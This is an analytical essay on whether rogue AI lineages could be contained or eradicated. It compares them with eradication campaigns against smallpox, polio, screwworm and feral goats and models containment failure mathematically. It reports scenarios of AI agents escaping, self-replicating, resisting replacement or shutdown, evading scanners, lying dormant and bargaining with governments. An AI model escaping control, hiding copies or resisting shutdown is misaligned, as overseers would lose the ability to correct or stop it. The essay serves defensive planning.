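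Shutting down the internet could stop a rogue AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, but the network has too many alternative routes for anyone to close them all. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of those records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

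Even a successful internet shutdown would leave existing copies of the rogue AI running, and people would have to organise their removal offline. Hunter AIs in distant data centres would lose contact with those copies, so any that worked remotely would have to finish before the shutdown. Vermeer suggests that governments might use AI tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and keep nuclear pulses as a last resort.

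Vermeer concludes that the existing tools probably wouldn't work, so preventing such an emergency matters most. He also wants governments to plan together beforehand, which could make local and national responses possible where one country acting alone would fail. He told Vox that he considers an extinction-level catastrophe unlikely, but that if a malevolent AI did spread around the world, "We have only bad options left to us."

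Chips that work only with valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, are one measure that would need such planning. According to Axios, the existing technology would have to become much harder to circumvent, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had it. These chips could deny a rogue AI computing power without anyone finding each copy, but they would not affect unrestricted chips already in use.

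### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer's paper starts after the authorities have identified a rogue AI as the threat, but an exercise he helped report on begins earlier, when nobody knows who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, a two-hour crisis game called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior officials advising the American president. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts.

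At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are starting to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

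In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they might want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while also asking for its help.

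When the players couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they also leaned towards stronger preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was attacking, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

After learning that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would ruin equipment people needed. Players in every run also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI to be already in place. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) similarly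 argues that neither country alone could manage crises triggered by autonomous agents.

The four games show how much depends on a fact that defenders may not have, but they were short and used invented facts, so they can't show what a real government would do. The scenario also gave the players a confirmed answer after a week, which spared them the hardest part of the investigation.

### Attribution before enforcement

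Policing rogue AI depends on attribution, which means working out who or what is responsible for an attack. If China had launched an attack and hunters then entered computers there, China would probably see this as a counterattack. If a rogue AI had launched the attack instead, the same operation could antagonise a government whose help the defenders needed. A rogue AI would benefit from leaving evidence that pointed to a state, and a state could try to avoid blame by claiming that its AI agents had gone rogue.

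Attribution may also make a hunter unnecessary, because if defenders trace the agents to a developer's own computers, the developer can switch them off. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to make that connection, but neither had to worry that a military response might begin in the meantime.

Officials should also be slow to believe that they are facing a rogue AI while confirmed cases are rare. Suppose they start with a 5% estimate that a rogue AI is responsible for an attack, and they have a test that points to a rogue AI in 90% of attacks by rogue AIs and 10% of other attacks. A positive result would raise their estimate to only about 32%. A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test would raise it to about 81%, but two tests that relied on the same forged logs wouldn't be independent.

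American agencies' definition of an AI incident depends partly on who is responsible. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance counts an agent's actions as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an adversary instructed them. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, its actions fall outside the definition, even if they do the same damage. Responders may therefore have to investigate before they know which kind of incident they are dealing with.

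Such investigations can be slow even for the companies that run the agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, says Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

RAND's later *Infinite Potential* report covers seven runs of a scenario without a rogue AI, in which China exploited American anger about AI through online influence campaigns and then physical attacks. The players again struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, but their opponent at least had a government they could warn. A rogue AI lineage might have nobody to warn, and defenders would have to tell its copies apart from legitimate AI on each machine before an enforcer could safely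 remove them.

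## What eradicating diseases and invasive species has required

People have long tried to find and eliminate every last member of a pest or disease population, and they have succeeded far more often on islands than anywhere else. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 780 cases in which people removed an invasive vertebrate, such as a rat, cat or goat, from an island. Public health workers have eradicated one human disease, smallpox. Researchers in both fields have published the conditions that an eradication campaign must meet, which can help us judge whether anyone could eradicate a rogue AI lineage or only contain it.

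### The published conditions

In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle reports the conclusions of a 1997 scientific workshop. Controlling a disease means reducing it to an acceptable level, and eliminating it means bringing it to zero in one region. Both are forms of containment. Eradication means bringing infections permanently to zero worldwide. Extinction means the germ no longer exists even in laboratories, and Dowdle knows of no example.

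Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease:

- An effective intervention can interrupt its transmission.
- A practical test can detect infections that might spread.
- The germ needs humans to complete its life cycle, with no reservoir in other vertebrates and no ability to multiply in the environment.

A reservoir doesn't make eradication impossible if people have tools that work on it. Even so, an international task force that assessed more than 80 diseases in 1993 thought only six could be eradicated.

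The equivalent list for pests comes from two Australian government scientists writing in the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*. They consider three conditions essential:

- Hunters remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every population density.
- No new animals enter the area.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk of removal.

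Three further conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than permanent control. Hunters must be able to detect the animals when few are left, the benefits must outweigh the costs after discounting, and the social and political setting must be suitable. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no case in which anyone had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

The removal condition is much stricter than it sounds because it must hold at every population density. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, hunters took 12 years to eradicate feral goats. The survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat, so their birth rate doubled, and hunters had to remove twice the share of goats to keep the population falling. The island covers less than 30 square kilometres, yet finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

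### Smallpox

In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox, but it made slow progress until it intensified the campaign in 1967. Field workers then searched for cases village by village, and at one point 150,000 people were searching in the Indian subcontinent. *Smallpox* describes how workers isolated each patient at or near home under round-the-clock guard and traced everyone the patient had met since falling ill. They vaccinated those contacts, along with the residents of neighbouring houses and of villages within five kilometres. This method, called ring vaccination, concentrated vaccination where the virus was likely to spread next.

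The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. *The cost of disease eradication* (1999) puts the cost at $300 million over less than ten years. By comparison, Americans spent $450 million over 50 years on bovine tuberculosis and cleared it from many herds.

Smallpox met Dowdle's conditions unusually well. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes that the virus infected only humans and couldn't lie dormant in them. Its rash was easy to recognise, one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, and even untrained staff could see whether a vaccination had worked. Field workers also had time to contain the disease, because a patient typically infected the next person about two weeks after catching the virus.

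In 1978, after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus killed one more person, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham. A laboratory on the floor below her was growing the virus. The official inquiry concluded that it had probably reached her through a service duct, though experts later disputed the route. In 1996 the WHO's member states resolved to destroy the remaining stocks in 1999. Laboratories still hold some, so smallpox is eradicated but not extinct by Dowdle's definitions.

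### Polio

Polio has been harder to eradicate, partly because the oral vaccine, the main tool against it, can cause the disease. In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate it by 2000. The campaign has cost roughly $20 billion. It has eradicated two of the three wild types of the virus and confined the third largely to Afghanistan and Pakistan.

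Most of this progress came from an oral vaccine containing live, weakened virus. The weakened virus can spread from a vaccinated child to others, which helps protect people vaccinators never reached. But where few people are immune, it can keep circulating, mutate and regain its ability to paralyse. In 2020, viruses descended from the vaccine paralysed more than 1,000 people, while the wild virus paralysed 140.

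Most of these outbreaks came from the vaccine's type 2 component. Wild type 2 was already gone, so in April 2016 health authorities tried to prevent such outbreaks by withdrawing that component worldwide within about two weeks. However, vaccine-derived strains were still circulating where vaccination was poor, and each new group of children had less protection against them. Authorities then had to fight the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. A redesigned vaccine, whose virus is less likely to regain its strength, came into use in 2021.

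Polio also fails the detection condition. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread far before a doctor sees a case.

### Malaria, 1955–1969

The WHO's malaria campaign relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT, because many mosquitoes rest there after biting. Health workers also treated patients with drugs such as chloroquine. If transmission stopped for about three years, the parasites in people's bodies would mostly die out, and spraying could end.

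The global campaign to eradicate malaria helped to clear the disease from Europe and several Caribbean islands, but it largely left out tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. Elsewhere, spraying DDT killed susceptible mosquitoes and left resistant ones to breed. Farmers increased the selection for resistance by using DDT on crops. Some mosquitoes avoided the insecticide by resting outdoors. Malaria parasites resistant to the drug chloroquine appeared in South-East Asia and South America around the end of the 1950s.

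Success also led governments to relax too early. Sri Lanka recorded 17 malaria cases in 1963 and cut back its spraying. By 1969 it had more than 500,000 a year, so cases had doubled about every five months. That same year the WHO gave up global malaria eradication as an immediate goal.

Donald Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, credits part of its success to lessons from the failed malaria campaign. In *Eradication*, he calls the malaria campaign costly. It spent more than a billion dollars, several times the cost of eradicating smallpox.

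### The New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow within two weeks. Since the 1950s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and its partners have fought the fly by breeding enormous numbers of them, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them, mostly from aircraft. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she leaves no offspring.

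Edward Knipling, the USDA entomologist who proposed the method, explained it with a simple model. Suppose there are *W* wild flies and *S* sterile ones, and the wild population would multiply by *r* in each generation if every mating were fertile. The next generation is then

*W*′ = *rW* × *W*/(*W* + *S*)

If *r* = 5 and people release nine million sterile flies per generation, a wild population of one million falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then disappears. Each generation is easier to suppress than the one before, because the same number of sterile flies competes with fewer wild ones. This is the reverse of what happened with the goats on Raoul Island. But if the wild population starts at three million, the same releases fail, and the population grows to 3.75 million in one generation. The method works only when the number of sterile flies is more than *r* − 1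 times the number of wild ones.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), USDA declared the United States free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The country still had 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The campaign then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. Screwworms remained widespread in South America, so the United States and Panama kept releasing sterile flies in the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia, to stop them returning. This barrier contained the screwworms for nearly two decades after a dedicated fly factory opened in Panama in 2006.

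USDA had spent about $20 million a year on the screwworm barrier since 2012, down from $28 million. The number of cattle in Darién doubled, from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022. Inspectors found 621 cases in the barrier zone in 2022, the most since 2006, and the factory raised its output of sterile flies from 20 million to 24 million a week. The screwworm still got through in 2023, and no government has announced why. Researchers suspect that decades of breeding in captivity had made the sterile males less attractive to wild females, and that there was too little spare capacity to regain control after the breach.

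The fly reached southern Mexico by November 2024, and on 3 June 2026 USDA confirmed the first American case of the outbreak, in a three-week-old calf in Texas. By 29 November there had been 191 infestations, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). With the August and September figures that Texas Public Radio reported, they divide up as follows:

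| Period in 2026 | New infestations in the United States |
|---|---|
| June and July | 44 |
| August | 4 |
| September | 3 |
| October | 36 |
| 1–29 November | 104 |

New World screwworm flies spread across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona when the weather cooled, after a late-summer lull that officials could easily have mistaken for success. An entomologist quoted in Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) thinks the lull occurred because South Texas was too hot and dry for the flies.

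The two working factories together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, which isn't enough for the whole area. USDA moved some releases from Texas to New Mexico and Arizona, and more cases then appeared in South Texas. A Texas factory that could add 300 million a week should open in April 2027, but a regional director of the state's animal health agency doesn't expect an adequate supply until late that year. Until then, the spread depends largely on how cold the winter is. Screwworm flies die after about three days below 48°F, and southern Arizona doesn't always get that cold. KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026) quotes an Arizona official who expects a "population explosion" if the fly reaches Florida and California this winter.

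By May 2026 USDA had committed about $1 billion in emergency money, most of it for the Texas factory. The same amount would have funded the old barrier for 50 years. Nobody knows exactly why the barrier failed, so more spending might not have saved it, but its budget had little to spare for a bad year.

### Goats on Isabela Island

Goats were destroying the vegetation on Isabela, the largest of the Galápagos Islands at about 4,600 square kilometres. Hunters began removing them from the northern part of the island in 2004. Carrion and colleagues report that hunters killed 62,818 goats on Isabela in two years for $4.1 million, or $65 each. They shot 89% of the goats from helicopters.

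By January 2005 the remaining goats were too scattered for this to work well, so the hunters began using Judas goats, which are captured goats fitted with radio collars and released. Goats like company, so these animals found the survivors, and the hunters followed the signal. The most useful were sterilised females treated to stay in heat. The team released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times, shooting 3,439 goats in their company and another 1,085 nearby. It removed the last goat from northern Isabela in December 2005 and left 266 Judas goats alive to reveal any it had missed.

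A few goats remained in the south of the island, where there is a town. Removing another 50 goats and 125 donkeys there cost $318,000, about $1,800 per animal. The cost rose even more steeply on nearby Santiago Island, where the first 78,579 goats cost about $52 each to remove, the last 1,000 cost $2,000 each, and the very last cost more than $10,000. *Factors and costs associated with removal of a newly established population* found a similar rise for wild pigs in Illinois, from $50 per pig for the first 99% to 84 times as much for the rest.

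People also brought goats back, and Carrion and colleagues count nine reintroductions in the Galápagos since 2000. Fishermen wanted a supply of meat, and some used goats as a threat in a dispute over fishing permits. In 2004, a protest sign carried a threat to put goats on Fernandina, a large island that had never had any. Finding and removing six goats that somebody had released on Santiago in 2009 cost $32,393.

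### Removing rogue AI faster than it copies itself

None of these works on diseases and pests discusses AI, so applying their conditions for eradication to rogue AI lineages is an inference. It is least certain where an AI could do something that a virus or pest cannot.

Ring vaccination worked because field workers could trace a patient's contacts faster than smallpox spread. If tracing took two days, the virus had completed about a seventh of a generation. A rogue AI that copied itself every hour, as agents managed in Palisade's tests, could go through 48 generations in those two days. Anthropic's researchers imagine slower replicators on household devices, which might double every three days and so would grow by about 60% in the same period. Defenders could plausibly use the equivalent of ring vaccination against these slower replicators by securing every machine that an infected one had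 contacted.

Defenders of software have a major advantage over the smallpox workers, who had to train 150,000 people and send them from door to door. Once someone works out how to recognise a rogue copy, defenders can send the method to every machine that accepts updates, perhaps within hours. Searching a million machines takes little more effort than searching a thousand, so the last copy on those machines needn't be much harder to find than the first.

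Suppose there are 100,000 rogue copies doubling every three days, and a daily scan removes 90% of them. After a week the expected number left is 0.05, so the copies are very probably all gone. But if 1% of the copies are on machines the scan never reaches, those 1,000 copies will have grown to about 5,000. Some owners ignored patches for Blaster and Conficker, which suggests that the real share would be higher than 1%.

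Removing replicators could also become easier as it proceeds if the defender repairs each machine after cleaning it, because the next copy then has one fewer place to run. If the defender only removes the copy, another can take its place, and the lineage recovers as Raoul Island's goats did when the vegetation grew back and the survivors had more food.

### Stored weights and new escapes

Rogue AI seems to fail the condition that nothing re-enters. People have downloaded open-weight models onto an unknown number of disks, and somebody could use any of those downloads to start a new lineage years after defenders had removed every running copy. Dowdle allows for a reservoir that people can treat, but defenders can't wipe disks they don't know about.

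A stored model is more like the smallpox virus in the Birmingham laboratory than a disease circulating in wild animals, because it does nothing until a person or another program runs it. Unlike stored smallpox, which has become more dangerous over time because few people under 50 have been vaccinated, a stored model may become less dangerous as long as people maintain their defences, since it would face software that newer models had helped to repair.

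New escapes from legitimate AI may be a bigger problem. Bomford and O'Brien thought eradicating feral goats from mainland Australia would require banning domestic goats across the grazing country, because escaped animals would keep restocking the wild herds. They also doubted that anyone could eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. The same reasoning implies that nobody could permanently eradicate rogue AI while companies ran millions of capable agents, which fits Cadotte's model of repeated escapes.

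Polio vaccinators accepted the risk of using a weakened virus that could spread because its spread helped immunize people. Enforcer AIs that copied themselves would offer a similar benefit and carry a similar risk, since a faulty copy could start the kind of lineage it was supposed to remove. If people withdrew the enforcers once the rogue lineages seemed to be gone, as they withdrew the type 2 vaccine, the faulty copies would meet less resistance. Freitas avoided this risk by designing defenders that couldn't reproduce, and the screwworm campaign likewise released sterile flies.

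Some people would also release rogue AI deliberately. Fishermen in the Galápagos used the threat of releasing goats as leverage over the park, though they did not want to destroy the islands. A group with a grievance and a capable open-weight model could make the same kind of threat. The park responded by reducing the number of goats on the inhabited islands, which left fewer to steal. For AI, that would mean restricting access to the most capable weights before anyone publishes them.

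### Copies beyond the defenders' reach

Every breeding individual must be at risk, so an eradication campaign cannot rely solely on a method that some individuals will always escape. Trap-shy animals and DDT-resistant mosquitoes survived because campaigns relied too much on one method. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, hunters eradicated possums by combining traps, poison and trained dogs, so an animal that avoided one was still exposed to the others.

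Defenders could combine methods against AI replicators too, for instance by scanning software and also checking payments and chip rentals. But the payment checks would miss a copy running on a stolen computer, and copies in a country that refuses to cooperate might be out of reach of every method.

An AI could also adapt without first surviving an attack. The goats on Raoul Island learned about hunters only by escaping from them. If defenders install a scanner on millions of machines, a rogue lineage can probably obtain a copy. It could then test changes to itself against the scanner in private until one got through. Defenders could keep some detection methods secret or run them on their own servers, but those methods would then protect fewer machines.

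Decoy servers could also make rogue agents waste their attempts to spread, much as the sterile flies in Knipling's method made wild ones waste their only mating. If there are nine decoys for every vulnerable machine and agents can't tell them apart, nine attempts in ten will fail. Repairing vulnerable machines would raise the ratio without adding decoys. This works only while agents can't recognise a decoy, and USDA's experience suggests that wild flies may become choosier about mates.

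### Knowing when none are left

The equivalent of a Judas goat would be a captured rogue copy that defenders let run under observation, hoping it would contact others. This might work on agents like those in July, which sought one another out. Bomford and O'Brien note that the technique fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable, and it would also fail with independent cells that never communicate. Unlike a goat, an AI could also suspect that a surviving companion was being used to find it.

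Confirming that eradication has succeeded is harder still. Park staff twice declared the Galápagos island of Pinta free of goats when some remained. USDA has traditionally waited for 12 months without a detection before declaring screwworm eradicated. That is a reasonable test for a fly that completes a generation in about three weeks, because a surviving population would have to breed some 17 times unnoticed. The test is less reliable for a rogue AI, which can survive without replicating if a copy of it sits unused on a disk.

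Failing to find a lineage is weaker evidence that it is gone if it could be dormant. Suppose defenders think there is a 50% chance that a lineage has survived, and that each month they would have a 30% chance of finding it if it were active. If a surviving lineage would certainly be active, a year without a detection lowers the probability that it survives to about 1.4%. But if there is an even chance that a surviving lineage is dormant, the probability falls only to about 34%, and further searching cannot bring it below a third.

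Smallpox couldn't lie dormant in the people it infected. Rogue AI may be closer to polio, in which most infections cause no symptoms, except that rogue AI could choose when to hide. For this reason alone, defenders probably couldn't confirm that they had eradicated a capable lineage.

### Cost and consent

Bomford and O'Brien warn that eradication can be a poor investment even where it is possible. In their hypothetical example, a campaign costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and then saves $8 a year forever. With no discounting, it breaks even after about 30 years, but at a discount rate of 10% it never does. The comparison with AI is weaker here because a few remaining goats do very little damage, whereas one capable rogue copy might do a great deal. That makes eradication more valuable against rogue AI, but it doesn't make it easier.

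Every campaign also needed permission to enter the places where its target was found. The United States and Mexico both wanted to eradicate the screwworm, but in 2025 the American agriculture secretary complained that Mexico was restricting the aircraft that dropped sterile flies and charging import duties on the flies. Her Mexican counterpart replied that the contractor had taken until March to meet a legal requirement to work with a local company. Hunter AIs that entered foreign computers would need permission from governments with much more to fear than Mexico had.

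Commercial interests can weaken containment even during an outbreak. In August, the USDA began reopening the southern border to Mexican cattle, starting with one crossing in Arizona, and it scheduled a fourth crossing to reopen on 30 November, at the end of the outbreak's worst month (USDA, 2026). Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases, and some ranchers wanted imports stopped again. The trade is worth a lot to feedlots and meat processors, and inspections may make it safe. AI companies and their customers would press just as hard to keep agents running after an escape.

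Bomford and O'Brien advise acting early, while a pest is confined to a small area and the public hasn't got used to it. When the screwworm appeared among deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, the federal government eradicated it by the following March for about $3.2 million, although nobody found out how it had arrived. The islands' isolation helped. Defenders would have a similar chance with a rogue lineage if they noticed it while it was still on one company's servers.

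## The risk of having to stop every rogue lineage

If defenders can't eradicate rogue AI, they have to contain it, and do so again each time another lineage escapes. Alvin Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline (2025), a variant of *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which defenders stop many lineages but miss one that becomes powerful enough to bargain with governments.

### From many rogue populations to one treaty

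In Ånestrand's scenario, somebody publishes the weights of a capable model in mid-2026, and people send out copies with money and instructions to replicate. By November, roughly 100,000 rogue AIs are running. About 70% earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare with resources from states, 7% have other aims and 3% try to cause destruction. Ånestrand assumes that a copy can pay for its own computers and that governments won't close most data centres because the economic cost would be too high.

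Defenders go after the destructive AIs first but never get rid of them all, because other rogue AIs keep turning destructive. If 1% of the other 97,000 turned destructive each month, defenders would have to remove about a third of the 3,000 destructive ones every month to keep their number steady, even if none of them copied itself.

In early 2027, China steals Agent-2, a stronger model built by the leading American company, and both countries use it for cyberattacks. A cloud provider realises that copies of Agent-2 are renting its computers. Reporting them would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so somebody there sells the model's weights instead. The rogue population reaches 1.7 million by the middle of the year. Governments could change the incentive to sell the weights by compensating companies that report rogue customers.

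Enforcement also meets political resistance. Some countries welcome rogue AIs as extra labour, and several hundred thousand of the AIs campaign for AI rights alongside a few million people. A terrorist group uses Agent-2 to work on a biological weapon. In August an engineered pandemic breaks out, but Ånestrand leaves open whether the group or careless researchers caused it.

In October, the American company's newest model, Agent-4, learns that a safer AI will replace it, and escapes. This requires only one containment failure, provided that discovering the escape isn't enough to reverse it. In an earlier post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Ånestrand expected Agent-4 to lie low while it built a successor, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. He also expected the company to hunt it with modified versions of Agent-4. Someone would first have to make those versions loyal, even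 though the model they were based on had just betrayed its developer.

The United States and China then jointly build Consensus-1, an aligned AI far more capable than humans, and introduce secure hardware that rogue AIs can't use. This requires them to solve alignment within months of Agent-4's escape, to trust each other after a year of cyberattacks, and to replace enough hardware before Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, grows too strong. They end up with more resources than Agent-5, but a war could destroy both sides. Agent-5 therefore accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

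In *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, Ånestrand argues that forecasting scenarios should follow the rules of probability, not fiction. If his own scenario needs six assumptions, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 26% chance. Small changes can also lead to a different ending. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two rivals only a month behind it and Agent-4 resists being shut down, and these differences change most of the later events.

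### What a settlement would require

Settling with a rogue AI could make sense even for the stronger side. If attacking Agent-5 carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, many people would prefer to give up some distant territory. But a settlement, like deterrence, works only with an AI that responds to threats and promises. Each side would also have to prove its strength without revealing how to defeat it, and be able to detect cheating.

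Agent-5 could make promises only for copies that obeyed it. Most of the 1.7 million rogue AIs in the scenario began separately and have different goals, so defenders would still have to police any that hadn't joined the agreement. Agent-5 might help, since those AIs would be its competitors too. The settlement would also give future AI systems a reason to escape, by showing that a rogue AI that survives long enough can win legal recognition and territory.

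### One failure in a thousand

Let *p* be the chance that a rogue lineage gets past the defenders and does irreversible harm. If *n* lineages escape and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each of 1,000 lineages, the chance that they fail to stop at least one is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, they would have to stop all but about one lineage in 100,000.

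The same problem arises over time. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding failure is 37% over a century and 0.004% over 1,000 years. If Ånestrand's treaty had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would be more likely than not to break down within 69 years.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, examines what it would take for anything to survive for ever, from computer data to a civilisation. The yearly risk can't stay constant, but it doesn't have to reach zero either. It has to shrink quickly enough for all future risks to add up to a finite total. If a 1% risk shrinks by 5% a year, the total hazard is

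0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2

The chance of never failing is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Eubanks would describe this as 20 "years at risk", because the whole of the future is as dangerous as 20 years at the starting level. The chance of never failing depends on both the starting risk and how fast it shrinks:

| Risk in the first year | Shrinks 1% a year | Shrinks 5% a year | Shrinks 20% a year |
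|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 37% | 82% | 95% |
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 14% | 61% |

If the annual risk shrinks by 5% a year, half of the total hazard falls in the first 14 years, so early improvements are worth much more than late ones. Surviving forever is also a stricter test than most people would apply. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, failure would eventually be certain, but the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years would be 93%.

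Growth in the number of rogue lineages can cancel out improvements in defence. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which many people or groups each have a small yearly chance of destroying it. If a constant number of them would give the civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, growth of 1% a year in their number would give it an even chance of lasting only about 190. The number of capable AI agents is growing much faster than 1% a year. If the number of escapes doubled every year, the risk from each lineage would have to fall by more than half each year for the total risk to shrink.

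### Lineages that die by chance

A lineage can die out even if its reproduction number is above 1, because defenders may happen to remove its first few copies before they reproduce. Suppose that each copy has a 60% chance of copying itself before anyone removes it, and the same chance again after every success. It then makes 1.5 copies on average, so *R* = 1.5. Let *q* be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy dies out. Either defenders remove the copy first, or it copies itself and both resulting lines have to die out:

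*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The solution is *q* = 2/3. In general, a lineage that starts with *n* copies dies out with probability 1/*R*^*n*. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for diseases. If ten independent lineages each start with one copy and have *R* = 1.5, there is only about a 2% chance that they all die out.

If each of the 1,000 lineages in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance of reaching *R* = 1.5, and only a third of those that reached it took off, the chance of at least one taking off would be 28% instead of 63%. Chance extinction can also mislead defenders into thinking they are in control. Three lineages with *R* = 1.5 would all die out 30% of the time, so a few escapes that die out are weak evidence that *R* is below 1.

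Defenders have to act quickly to benefit from this luck. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) calculates how many people must be infected before a large outbreak is very likely. Its formula implies that a lineage with *R* = 1.5 has less than a 1% chance of dying out by luck once it has 12 copies. If each copy reproduced about once an hour, the lineage could reach that size within a working day. When smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1966, an outbreak was almost certain after about nine cases, but doctors didn't recognise the disease until around the 45th.

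Rogue lineages are more likely to die out by chance when a few copies do most of the spreading. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* finds that, with *R* at 2.12 and no control measures, over 70% of outbreaks that start with one person die out within four months. The simple formula gives only 47%. If health workers isolate more than half of the cases, over 90% die out. AI copies would probably spread unevenly too, since one on a data-centre chip can do far more than one on a TV box. But the lineages that survive can grow very fast. In Singapore's 2003 SARS outbreak, the first reported patient infected at least 21 others.

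Even a lineage with *R* below 1 can be dangerous while it is dying out. It produces 1/(1 − *R*) copies on average, including the first, and any of them might find a way to spread faster. Suppose each copy has a 0.01% chance of doing so. At *R* = 0.9, a lineage produces ten copies on average and has about a 0.1% chance, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 lineages succeeds is again 63%. At *R* = 0.5, a lineage produces two copies on average, and the chance across 1,000 lineages falls to 18%. Enforcers can therefore reduce this risk a lot by pushing *R* well below 1.

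### Whether an escape is final

These calculations are too pessimistic if defenders can recover from a failure. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes OpenAI agents that used an obscure German wiki in mid-June to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. As in the Hugging Face attack, the agents had got around their restrictions without causing lasting harm.

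Other cases may have gone unnoticed. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. If agents escape ten times as often as anybody notices and usually do no lasting harm, each escape is less dangerous than it seems, but there are ten times as many to stop.

Ånestrand's scenario also gives some reason to doubt that one escape would be final, because its society survives well over a million rogue AIs and a pandemic. The four earlier scenarios he compares in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* have more varied outcomes. In one, a rogue AI eliminates humanity within a month, while in another, weak agents leak onto the internet and become one of many pressures on governments. Much of the difference comes from how fast the AI can improve, whether it escapes unnoticed and what it can do in the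 physical world. An escape is close to final only if the lineage can do irreparable harm, or become too strong to stop, before defenders recover.

It therefore helps to divide *p* into stages. If a lineage has a 10% chance of getting past the first defences, a one-in-three chance of then taking off, and a 3% chance of doing irreversible harm before defenders contain it, *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of these chances halves *p*, so defenders who can't reduce escapes any further could concentrate on recovering from them.

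Defenders can also learn from each lineage they meet. If the second lineage were half as likely as the first to defeat them, the third a third as likely, and so on, a starting risk of 0.1% would add up to under 1% over 1,000 lineages, instead of the 63% it would reach if the risk stayed constant. This only works if lessons from old lineages apply to new ones. In the Rogue Replication Timeline they often don't, because Agent-2 gets past most of the identity checks and other obstacles that people designed for weaker models.

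Rogue lineages can improve their odds of survival by keeping more copies of themselves. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, replacing any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year, the data has a 29% chance of surviving for ever. A rogue lineage could do the same by adding one independent hiding place a year. People have only one civilisation, so they can't protect it with spares and have to get better at predicting and avoiding threats.

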